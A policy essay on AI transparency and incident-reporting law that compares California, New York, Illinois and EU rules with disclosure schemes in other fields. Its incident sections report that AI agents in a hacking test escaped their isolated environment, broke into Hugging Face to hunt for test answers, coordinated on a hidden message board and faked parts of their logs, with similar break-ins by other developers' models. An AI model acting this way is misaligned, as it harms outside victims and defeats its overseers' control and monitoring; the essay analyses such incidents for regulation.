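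Developers also test models to find faults that would annoy customers, and a disclosure duty wouldn't stop them. It would probably most discourage tests with little commercial use and a real chance of alarming results, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A law could require the test as well as the disclosure, which works if an official can specify the test in advance. But a law can't easily require a company to try hard, and a developer that must test for something dangerous can still choose a weak test.

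### What companies publish voluntarily

A Stanford-led index measures how much developers publish about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. In its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies scored 40 out of 100 on average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about their training data and the computing power used for training.

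The average score on the index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, according to figures cited by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), and then fell to 40. Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. It was also the first to change the original indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. The new companies can't account for Meta's drop from 60 to 31, but Meta also faced different questions from the year before.

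The range of scores is better evidence against unravelling than the trend is. IBM shows that a company can publish nearly everything on the list and stay in business, and the companies that scored 14 show that customers do little to penalise companies for not disclosing. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, and that there is no strong industry-wide incentive for it.

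Business customers may lead developers to disclose more. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies that sell to other businesses got about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosures about how they built their models. Business customers' purchasing departments ask questions and can take a refusal to answer as a bad sign, as unravelling requires. But the group has only four companies, so IBM alone could account for much of the difference.

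The index gives points for publishing, whatever the published facts are, so a company with a dangerous model could score 95. The 2025 edition also came out before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it can't show whether the law has changed anything.

### Telling the state but not the public

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, they had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

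The objection that disclosure helps attackers is strongest here, because anyone who had the method might be able to use it, and replacing encryption takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. By telling the government privately, they let officials act without informing attackers. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for faster encryption upgrades, starting immediately, and cited private disclosures from AI companies, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report for the news site Axios in *The world is not ending*.

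The partial secrecy caused confusion and alarm. On the same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Rumours spread that AI was about to solve a famous mathematical problem with large implications for encryption, and Bitcoin plunged. In their statement on the Saturday, the companies gave the reassuring facts that the weaknesses don't affect the newer US encryption standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

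That sequence resembles a small case of unravelling. People who knew that something was wrong, but not what, began to assume the worst, which gave the companies and the government a reason to publish whatever good news they had. This worked because people already knew from the NSA's warning that a secret existed. If both companies had kept quiet from the start, outsiders would have had no reason to infer anything from their silence.

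The companies cite no legal duty to report the weaknesses, so the next developer might not report those it finds. The public has to trust the government's judgement as well as the companies', and an agency whose work includes breaking codes may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. A duty to report to the state would deal with the first problem, but the public would still have to trust the government's judgement.

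### What the laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made some of this voluntary disclosure mandatory. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of California's law word for word. The EU's rules come from its AI Act and a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused.

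| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; the safety duties normally start above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
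| Published | A safety framework; a report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments and results | The same | A summary of the training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| Filed privately | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, every three months or on another schedule the developer chooses | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule; also a statement of who owns the company | Under the Code, the full safety framework and a full safety report on each model |
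| Who enforces it | The attorney general, in court | The attorney general, with a new office that can write rules | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A safety framework is a company's own description of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. California and New York define catastrophic risk as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. Both states also require incident reports.

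The American state laws give the public more information than the EU does, but the EU gives its regulator more. California officials receive a summary of a risk assessment, while officials in Brussels should receive the company's full report. The American arrangement is better for informing customers and researchers, but the European one seems better for information that could help rivals or attackers, provided the AI Office has enough skilled people to read the reports.

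Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, follows the California model and adds outside audits. Leading developers must have independent auditors check each year whether they follow their own frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. New York's maximum fines were also reduced from $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

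OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. One possible explanation is unravelling, since a company that expects to do well in an audit gains from having one that customers believe. Alternatively, OpenAI may have endorsed the law because it can afford auditors more easily than smaller competitors can, or because it would prefer one set of state rules to fifty.

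The state laws may not last. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government could challenge or override some of them.

### A duty to keep promises

SB 53 makes a large developer follow the framework it publishes, but the developer writes the framework. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends this as a way out of a dilemma. If governments write detailed rules now, they may lock in bad ones, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. The law therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later policy, while public bodies check what the companies claim. (One of the co-authors has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the California office that receives the filings.)

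John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a reasonable argument for disclosure over fixed technical standards, but it depends on someone checking that developers comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

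In September 2026, a public dispute over OpenAI's compliance went much as the group had expected. In May, the company had published a framework under which it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog, found no tiers in the documents for the next three releases, the last of which was GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the two main models under a different internal framework, which, according to the Midas Project, doesn't cover loss of control.

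OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 requires the public report to summarise assessments made under the framework. The case is good evidence that published promises help outsiders, because the Midas Project only had to compare public documents. That comparison couldn't have shown whether a published tier was correct.

Developers also have an incentive to promise less, because a company breaks the law when it fails to do what its framework says. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies have complete freedom to choose their own rules. A developer that changes its framework significantly must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public would at least be able to see if it had significantly weakened its commitments.

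The American fines are small relative to these companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3%, or $600 million. If the chance of getting caught is one in ten, a $1 million fine outweighs the gain from hiding something only when that gain is below $100,000. Bad publicity, investors' reactions and the risk of other lawsuits probably deter developers more than the fine does.

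A state can also demand documents in an investigation, but that can be slow and incomplete. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during tests. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the state is relying at least partly on laws much older than SB 53.

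SB 53 may make later investigations easier. A developer can redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator would therefore know that the full version existed and could ask for it.

Audits are a more regular check. In Illinois, the auditor tests whether a company keeps the promises in its framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* reports that California has also passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, with a full registry due by January 2029. Frontier models will probably have changed a great deal by then.

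### What to ask about internal models

SB 53 requires companies to summarize their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, but lets them decide what to include. The EU's Code is a little more specific, since a model report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions that such disclosures could answer.

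Their questions cover what the models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards exist and who is in charge. A developer would report how long its agents typically run without human direction, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. It would also report what share of the computing power it uses to run models goes to internal ones, whether it had tried to make a model fool its own monitors, how many employees can use the model, and which uses it prohibits.

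Companies might find some of these facts impossible to collect, as has happened with other disclosure laws. The United States requires listed companies to report whether certain minerals in their products originated in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups profited from mining. The Government Accountability Office examined the first reports, filed in 2014, and estimated that about two-thirds of the companies couldn't determine where their minerals came from. The minerals had passed through a long chain of suppliers and smelters that the companies didn't control.

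Most of the facts on Charnock and colleagues' list are easier to find because they concern the developer's own computers and staff. A company can work out from its logs how long agents ran and who approved a change. Test scores are harder to establish. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting them after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, on benchmarks that developers already use for public releases. They acknowledge that these tests are difficult to run well and may be approaching saturation. It is harder still to establish whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a duty to report a precise number would mostly produce false precision. A sensible law would require counts where the company can produce them, and elsewhere a description of what the company tried and how unsure it is.

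Rivals could learn from the answers too. A sudden shift of computing power to internal research might reveal a company's strategy and push competitors to speed up. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer publish rounded or relative figures, delay some disclosures, and share sensitive details only with regulators or with outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements. They would protect details of monitoring systems in a similar way, because an attacker or a model trying to escape oversight could use them. These measures seem adequate for most of the list, since a regulator rarely needs to publish a number to act on it.

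A developer that reports letting agents run for days with little human review may attract a regulator's attention, and keeping the report secret from competitors doesn't prevent that. Charnock and colleagues argue that finding such problems early is in the company's own interest, but this only partly answers the concern that disclosure would embarrass the company. The argument probably holds for a problem that would soon cause an accident, and less so for one that might never come to light. A legal duty adds most in the second case, because a developer has little reason to volunteer facts that only make its regulator stricter.

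### Restaurant grades and toxic chemicals

The best-known evidence that disclosure works comes from restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards, marked A, B or C, for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California. Inspection scores rose after the cards were introduced. Revenue rose by about 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by 20%, and Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner.

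Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, added more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the evidence did not support the claim that the cards had reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same method showed the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties that hadn't changed their restaurant grading.

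Diners may still have noticed the cards, and restaurants may have made improvements too small to show in hospital records, but the reanalysis removes the best evidence that the cards prevented harm. Conditions for disclosure were also unusually good. A government inspector did the measuring, the result was a single letter, and people saw it when deciding where to eat. A developer's report on a new model, by contrast, is long, technical and written by the company itself.

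Hardly anyone will read such a report, but it can still work if the few who do are able to act on it. One small watchdog read OpenAI's framework closely enough to start a public dispute about it. Critics of disclosure laws argue that unread information changes nothing, and few people do read the fine print. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to 90 software sellers' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

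The Toxics Release Inventory, a US register of industrial chemical releases, shows what a few attentive readers can do. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Each year, factories must report how much of each listed chemical they released, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The register sets no limit on releases.

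*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the first set of figures lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half.

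The decline cannot all be attributed to the register. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the agency ran a voluntary programme to reduce some of the same chemicals. Some of the decline was also in reporting rather than in releases, because a factory that uses less than a threshold amount of a chemical doesn't have to report it, even if it releases nearly as much as before. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that factories dropping below the threshold could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

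The law also lets factories estimate their releases when they have no measurements. This avoids requiring data that are impossible to collect, but it makes the figures harder to trust. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from the agency's air monitors and found that large reported drops in releases didn't always correspond to similar drops in air concentrations. The first digits of the reported figures for lead and nitric acid also followed an unnatural pattern, which suggests that some companies weren't reporting accurately.

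De Marchi and Hamilton could check the factories because the government had its own instruments outside the fence. Regulators have nothing similar for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports of critical incidents, but it sets out no such duty for the summaries it receives on internal use, so officials may not have to read them. Those summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law.

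## What can incident reporting tell a regulator?

Incident reporting is a duty or scheme to notify an authority after a failure or a near miss, meaning a failure that could have caused serious harm but didn't. It can cover failures nobody expected, whereas a developer's pre-release report covers only the failures somebody thought to test for.

Rare failures appear in use partly because models are used so often. A test will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million uses, but if people use the model ten million times a day, it will happen about ten times a day. Other failures depend on conditions that no test reproduces. Sheahan (2026) argues in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, that some problems inevitably emerge only in real use, however extensive the testing.

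OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had missed. In response, OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A regulator with only the original test results would not have known about these problems. OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it worked out that its agents had broken into another company's systems.

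### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach, and when

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models had weaker safeguards than its public products, and the AI agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated system. Without being told to, some got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

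OpenAI had early warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with the outage didn't know about the message board or realise how much the agents were communicating. They had the damage repaired, and the tests resumed. The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's servers by 11 July.

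Hugging Face, the victim, went public before OpenAI did. It detected and stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was. A security alert prompted OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and its staff made the connection to the Hugging Face attack the next day. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, ten days after the break-in and about eight weeks after its own team had seen the first signs.

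Hugging Face also published the details sooner. In late July it released a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said in the updated statement that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. Its full technical report came out on 26 August, alongside a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited those investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report is therefore useful evidence of how the models behaved, but it leaves out most of the hidden action, namely how much care OpenAI took.

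The investigations did produce findings that an ordinary release report would not have contained. Before the breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the breach. Agents seem to have been much more likely to look for help outside when they had a task they couldn't do. Any company that gives agents very hard tests could use that finding, and a regulator could ask each of these companies what its agents do when they get stuck.

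### Why California received no report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The hack injured nobody, and three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk.

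The fourth kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The state could therefore arguably have treated the breach as reportable. The emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

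Federal law didn't fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that an American company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the case involves a data breach, harm to consumers, an effect on investors or an industry-specific rule.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act, though future incidents may not be. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably wasn't reportable, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market.

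### The incidents that came out afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure gave other developers a reason to check their own records. Anthropic found that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta also disclosed unauthorised access to an outside organisation. Prompting such checks is probably the most useful thing an incident report can do, because a company that knows how a competitor's model failed can look for the same failure in its own models.

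Outsiders discovered two more cases involving OpenAI. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had been writing to outside websites and that it hadn't told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A week later, security researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that the company couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit a security flaw.

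Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal EU report on the wiki or on RubyGems. The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but isn't entirely clear about how serious they must be, so OpenAI may have read the duty narrowly.

How a company classifies an incident also affects who hears about it. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, a category with an established procedure. It treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning a model acted against its developer's intentions. The company's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI adopted a voluntary framework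 for disclosing misalignment and published six more cases.

### What the laws count as an incident

Laws on AI incident reporting are very new. By July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

| | California | New York (from January 2027) | European Union |
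|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Largely the same as California | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure; under the Code of Practice, also serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
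| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new state office, DIGIT | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law; the state publishes an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Goes to the state, not the public | Goes to the authorities, not the public |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Largely the same as California | No duty to report |
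| Internal use | Covered if it leads to one of the listed events | Largely the same as California | Disputed, because of the exemption for research and testing |

Illinois, whose law follows California's, could learn more from its yearly audits. If a developer's safety framework sets out how it identifies and handles incidents, the auditor should be able to find incidents that the developer missed or left out.

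An earlier version of New York's bill defined incidents much more broadly, covering events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesperson for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm.

The Code's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of an incident. The company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, for example, and fifteen to report serious harm to health or property. An abandoned wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit any category. If companies had been required to report near misses within fifteen days, an official could have seen OpenAI's late-May warning signs by mid-June, almost a month before the break-in. But the team that saw the signs would have had to recognise their importance, and OpenAI's own account suggests that nobody did.

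### A discount for owning up

A company that has broken a rule will usually keep quiet if it expects to get away with it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how a regulator can get it to report without weakening the rule. Suppose a violation carries a fine of 100 and the regulator detects 20% of violations. A company that stays silent expects to pay 20. If the regulator charges 20 to any company that reports itself, a violation costs the same as before, so the fine deters just as well. (A charge of 19 would give the company a definite reason to report.)

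The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to find the companies that report. Suppose 100 companies each commit a violation that carries a fine of 100, and each violation costs the regulator 50 to uncover. Without self-reporting, the regulator uncovers 20 violations, spends 1,000 and collects 2,000 in fines. With self-reporting, all 100 companies report and pay 20 each, so it still collects 2,000 and spends nothing to uncover them. It must still be able to catch a fifth of the companies that stay silent, or companies will stop reporting. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a fixed 20 instead of risking a fine of 100.

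A safe harbour is a promise to punish a company less, or not at all, if it reports an incident. Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports a discount for violations but not an amnesty. If companies that reported a violation paid no fine, they would have less reason to prevent one. An amnesty is easier to defend for a near miss that broke no rule, because the regulator has no fine to waive.

The discount must also account for the other costs of reporting. Suppose an incident costs the company 30 in lawsuits and lost customers if it becomes public, whether or not the company reported it. A silent company expects to lose 20% of 130, which is 26. A company that reports loses 30 before it pays any fine, so it will stay silent even if the regulator offers a full amnesty. The regulator could keep reports confidential, which avoids most of the 30, or raise the fine for concealment to 200. With the higher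 fine, a silent company expects to lose 20% of 230, or 46, so the regulator can fine companies that report up to 16.

The theory assumes that violators know what they have done. If the law fines only companies that knowingly conceal a violation, a company that monitors its agents pays 20 for each violation it finds, and a company that doesn't look pays nothing. The regulator can remove that advantage by also fining companies 100 for violations they failed to notice. At the same 20% detection rate, a company that doesn't look then also pays 20 per violation on average. A safe harbour for reporting should therefore come with a duty to monitor.

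### What pilots tell NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish them, has collected the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts read each report, sometimes call the person who sent it, and remove identifying details before adding it to a database. They return the part of the form with the person's name on it as proof of filing.

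The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty for a pilot who filed a report within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no other proven violation in the previous five years.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. NASA warns that they are not a representative sample, because people choose whether to file and some groups, such as airline pilots, file far more than others. A pilot who thinks radar recorded a mistake also has more reason to report it than one who thinks nobody noticed. The number of reports about a problem is therefore only a minimum for how often it happens, and an increase could mean that pilots are making more mistakes or that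 they are more willing to admit them.

Anonymity would work badly for frontier developers. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and a report about a missed altitude could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies run large cybersecurity tests on frontier agents, so an expert could probably guess which company sent a report about such a test. Anonymity is more practical for individual employees, since the companies employ thousands of people who might notice a problem.

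The penalty waiver would also be riskier in AI than in aviation. Pilots are on the plane, so they have a strong reason to avoid accidents whatever the FAA does. A developer saves money by taking less care, and other people bear much of the harm, so fines are more important.

Sending reports to a body separate from the enforcer seems to transfer best to AI. A body that can't fine anyone and has experts who can ask follow-up questions could pass a warning from one developer to the others. California already does this in part, since its emergency office receives the reports and its attorney general brings the cases. By contrast, New York's DIGIT will both monitor incidents and enforce the law, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

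### GovAI's seven recommendations

In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently rather than relying on voluntary reports, but AI has no equivalent. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, proposes similar investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses. It points out that the public learned about the summer's cases from companies, their victims, independent researchers and government testers, even though several places already had reporting laws.

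The brief proposes extending the duty to near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Together, these changes would cover the Hugging Face breach and the warning signs in May. Developers would have to preserve specified data for investigators to examine. They would also need more reliable ways to show whose agent did what. This would have helped Hugging Face, which disclosed the breach without knowing who had attacked it.

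GovAI also recommends that governments test safe harbours for early and candid reports. A trial makes sense because how much to reduce penalties depends on how many incidents a regulator would catch anyway, which nobody knows for AI. Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and regulators would check the fixes and make sure the lessons reached the rest of the industry. The AI Act doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely, so OpenAI could notify the AI Office without sharing what it had learned with other developers.

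One objection is that a wider duty to report would produce too many reports. Agents probably misbehave in small ways all the time, as Claude did when it got around a paywall for vote counts. Suppose officials can read 500 reports a year properly. If a narrow duty brings in 500 reports, of which 50 matter, they find all 50. If a wider duty brings in 10,000, of which 80 matter, and they read 500 at random, they find about four.

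Over-reporting has been a problem in banking. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, argued that heavy fines for failing to report suspected money laundering lead banks to report harmless transactions too, which makes the reports less informative. Ranking reports by severity would help a good deal. Developers could report a break-in within days and send a monthly table of counts for minor cases, with a few described in detail. That requires agreement on what counts as minor, and Matias and Zhang point out that there are no standards yet for AI incidents or for how to report on them afterwards.

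### When a low count is bad news

Developers can't report incidents they haven't detected. OpenAI had systems that monitored agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may never see what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain that puts a model into use. They also warn that reinforcement learning can reward models for misleading investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this.

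Poor detection can make a careless company look safe. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents a year and detects 80% of them, while another has 200 and detects 10%. The first reports 80 and the second 20. A regulator that ranked them by number of reports would investigate the wrong company, and an official who publicly criticised the first for its high total would give both a reason to look less hard for incidents.

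Regulators can use incidents that outsiders discover independently to roughly correct a company's own count. If outsiders find ten incidents and the company had already recorded four of them, it probably detects about 40% of incidents of that kind. If it recorded 20 in total, the true number is nearer 50. The estimate doesn't work for failures that leave no trace outside the company, but it is better than assuming the company's count is complete. California's reporting system helps a little because, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, it accepts reports from the public as well as from developers.

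The absence of reports is even harder to interpret. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The reporting threshold is so high that a company could have filed nothing whether it complied fully or ignored the law.

### The European Commission's questions

By mid-October, the European Commission's AI Office had directly asked OpenAI and Anthropic for some of the missing information about the summer's break-ins because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

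In November, the Commission followed up with both companies, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting technically harder to monitor. That may be the most important question, because if the reports are right, companies will detect a smaller share of incidents and their incident counts will become less reliable over time.

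A regulator with the power to demand answers doesn't have to wait for an incident to meet a reporting threshold, but the Commission sent these requests only after the break-ins were public.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment despite the Act's exemption for research. Legal experts doubt this because both companies' models got out during testing. If they are right, a developer could legally choose not to tell the AI Office about the next such breach.

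## When does a government need its own evaluators?

The European Commission can make OpenAI and Anthropic answer its questions, but somebody still has to check whether the answers are right. The same is true of the summaries that companies file in California and of incident reports everywhere. Whoever does the checking needs the skill to understand the tests, access to the model or the raw data, and no reason to prefer one result over another. A government can employ such people itself or leave most of the checking to private evaluators. Either way, it needs some staff of its own who can repeat a test, because otherwise it can't tell whether an auditor was careful.

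### What three public bodies can do now

Public evaluation capacity is the staff, computing power, access and legal authority that let a government test models itself. Britain, the United States and the EU have each built part of it.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $80 million a year, plus a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year | About €9 million of outside safety contracts put to tender in 2025, besides its own staff |
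| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | A small team with no permanent head | More than 125 in 2025, for all its work on AI |
| Power to demand a model | None | None | Yes, for models on the EU market, with fines since August 2026 |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary, and interrupted in autumn 2026 | Voluntary | Disputed, because of the AI Act's exemption for research and testing |

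The British institute is probably the most capable of the three. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) is the source for the extra £120 million.

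But the institute relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that such cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release or disclosure of incidents. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act if the institute and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe. That last problem would remain even if every developer shared every model.

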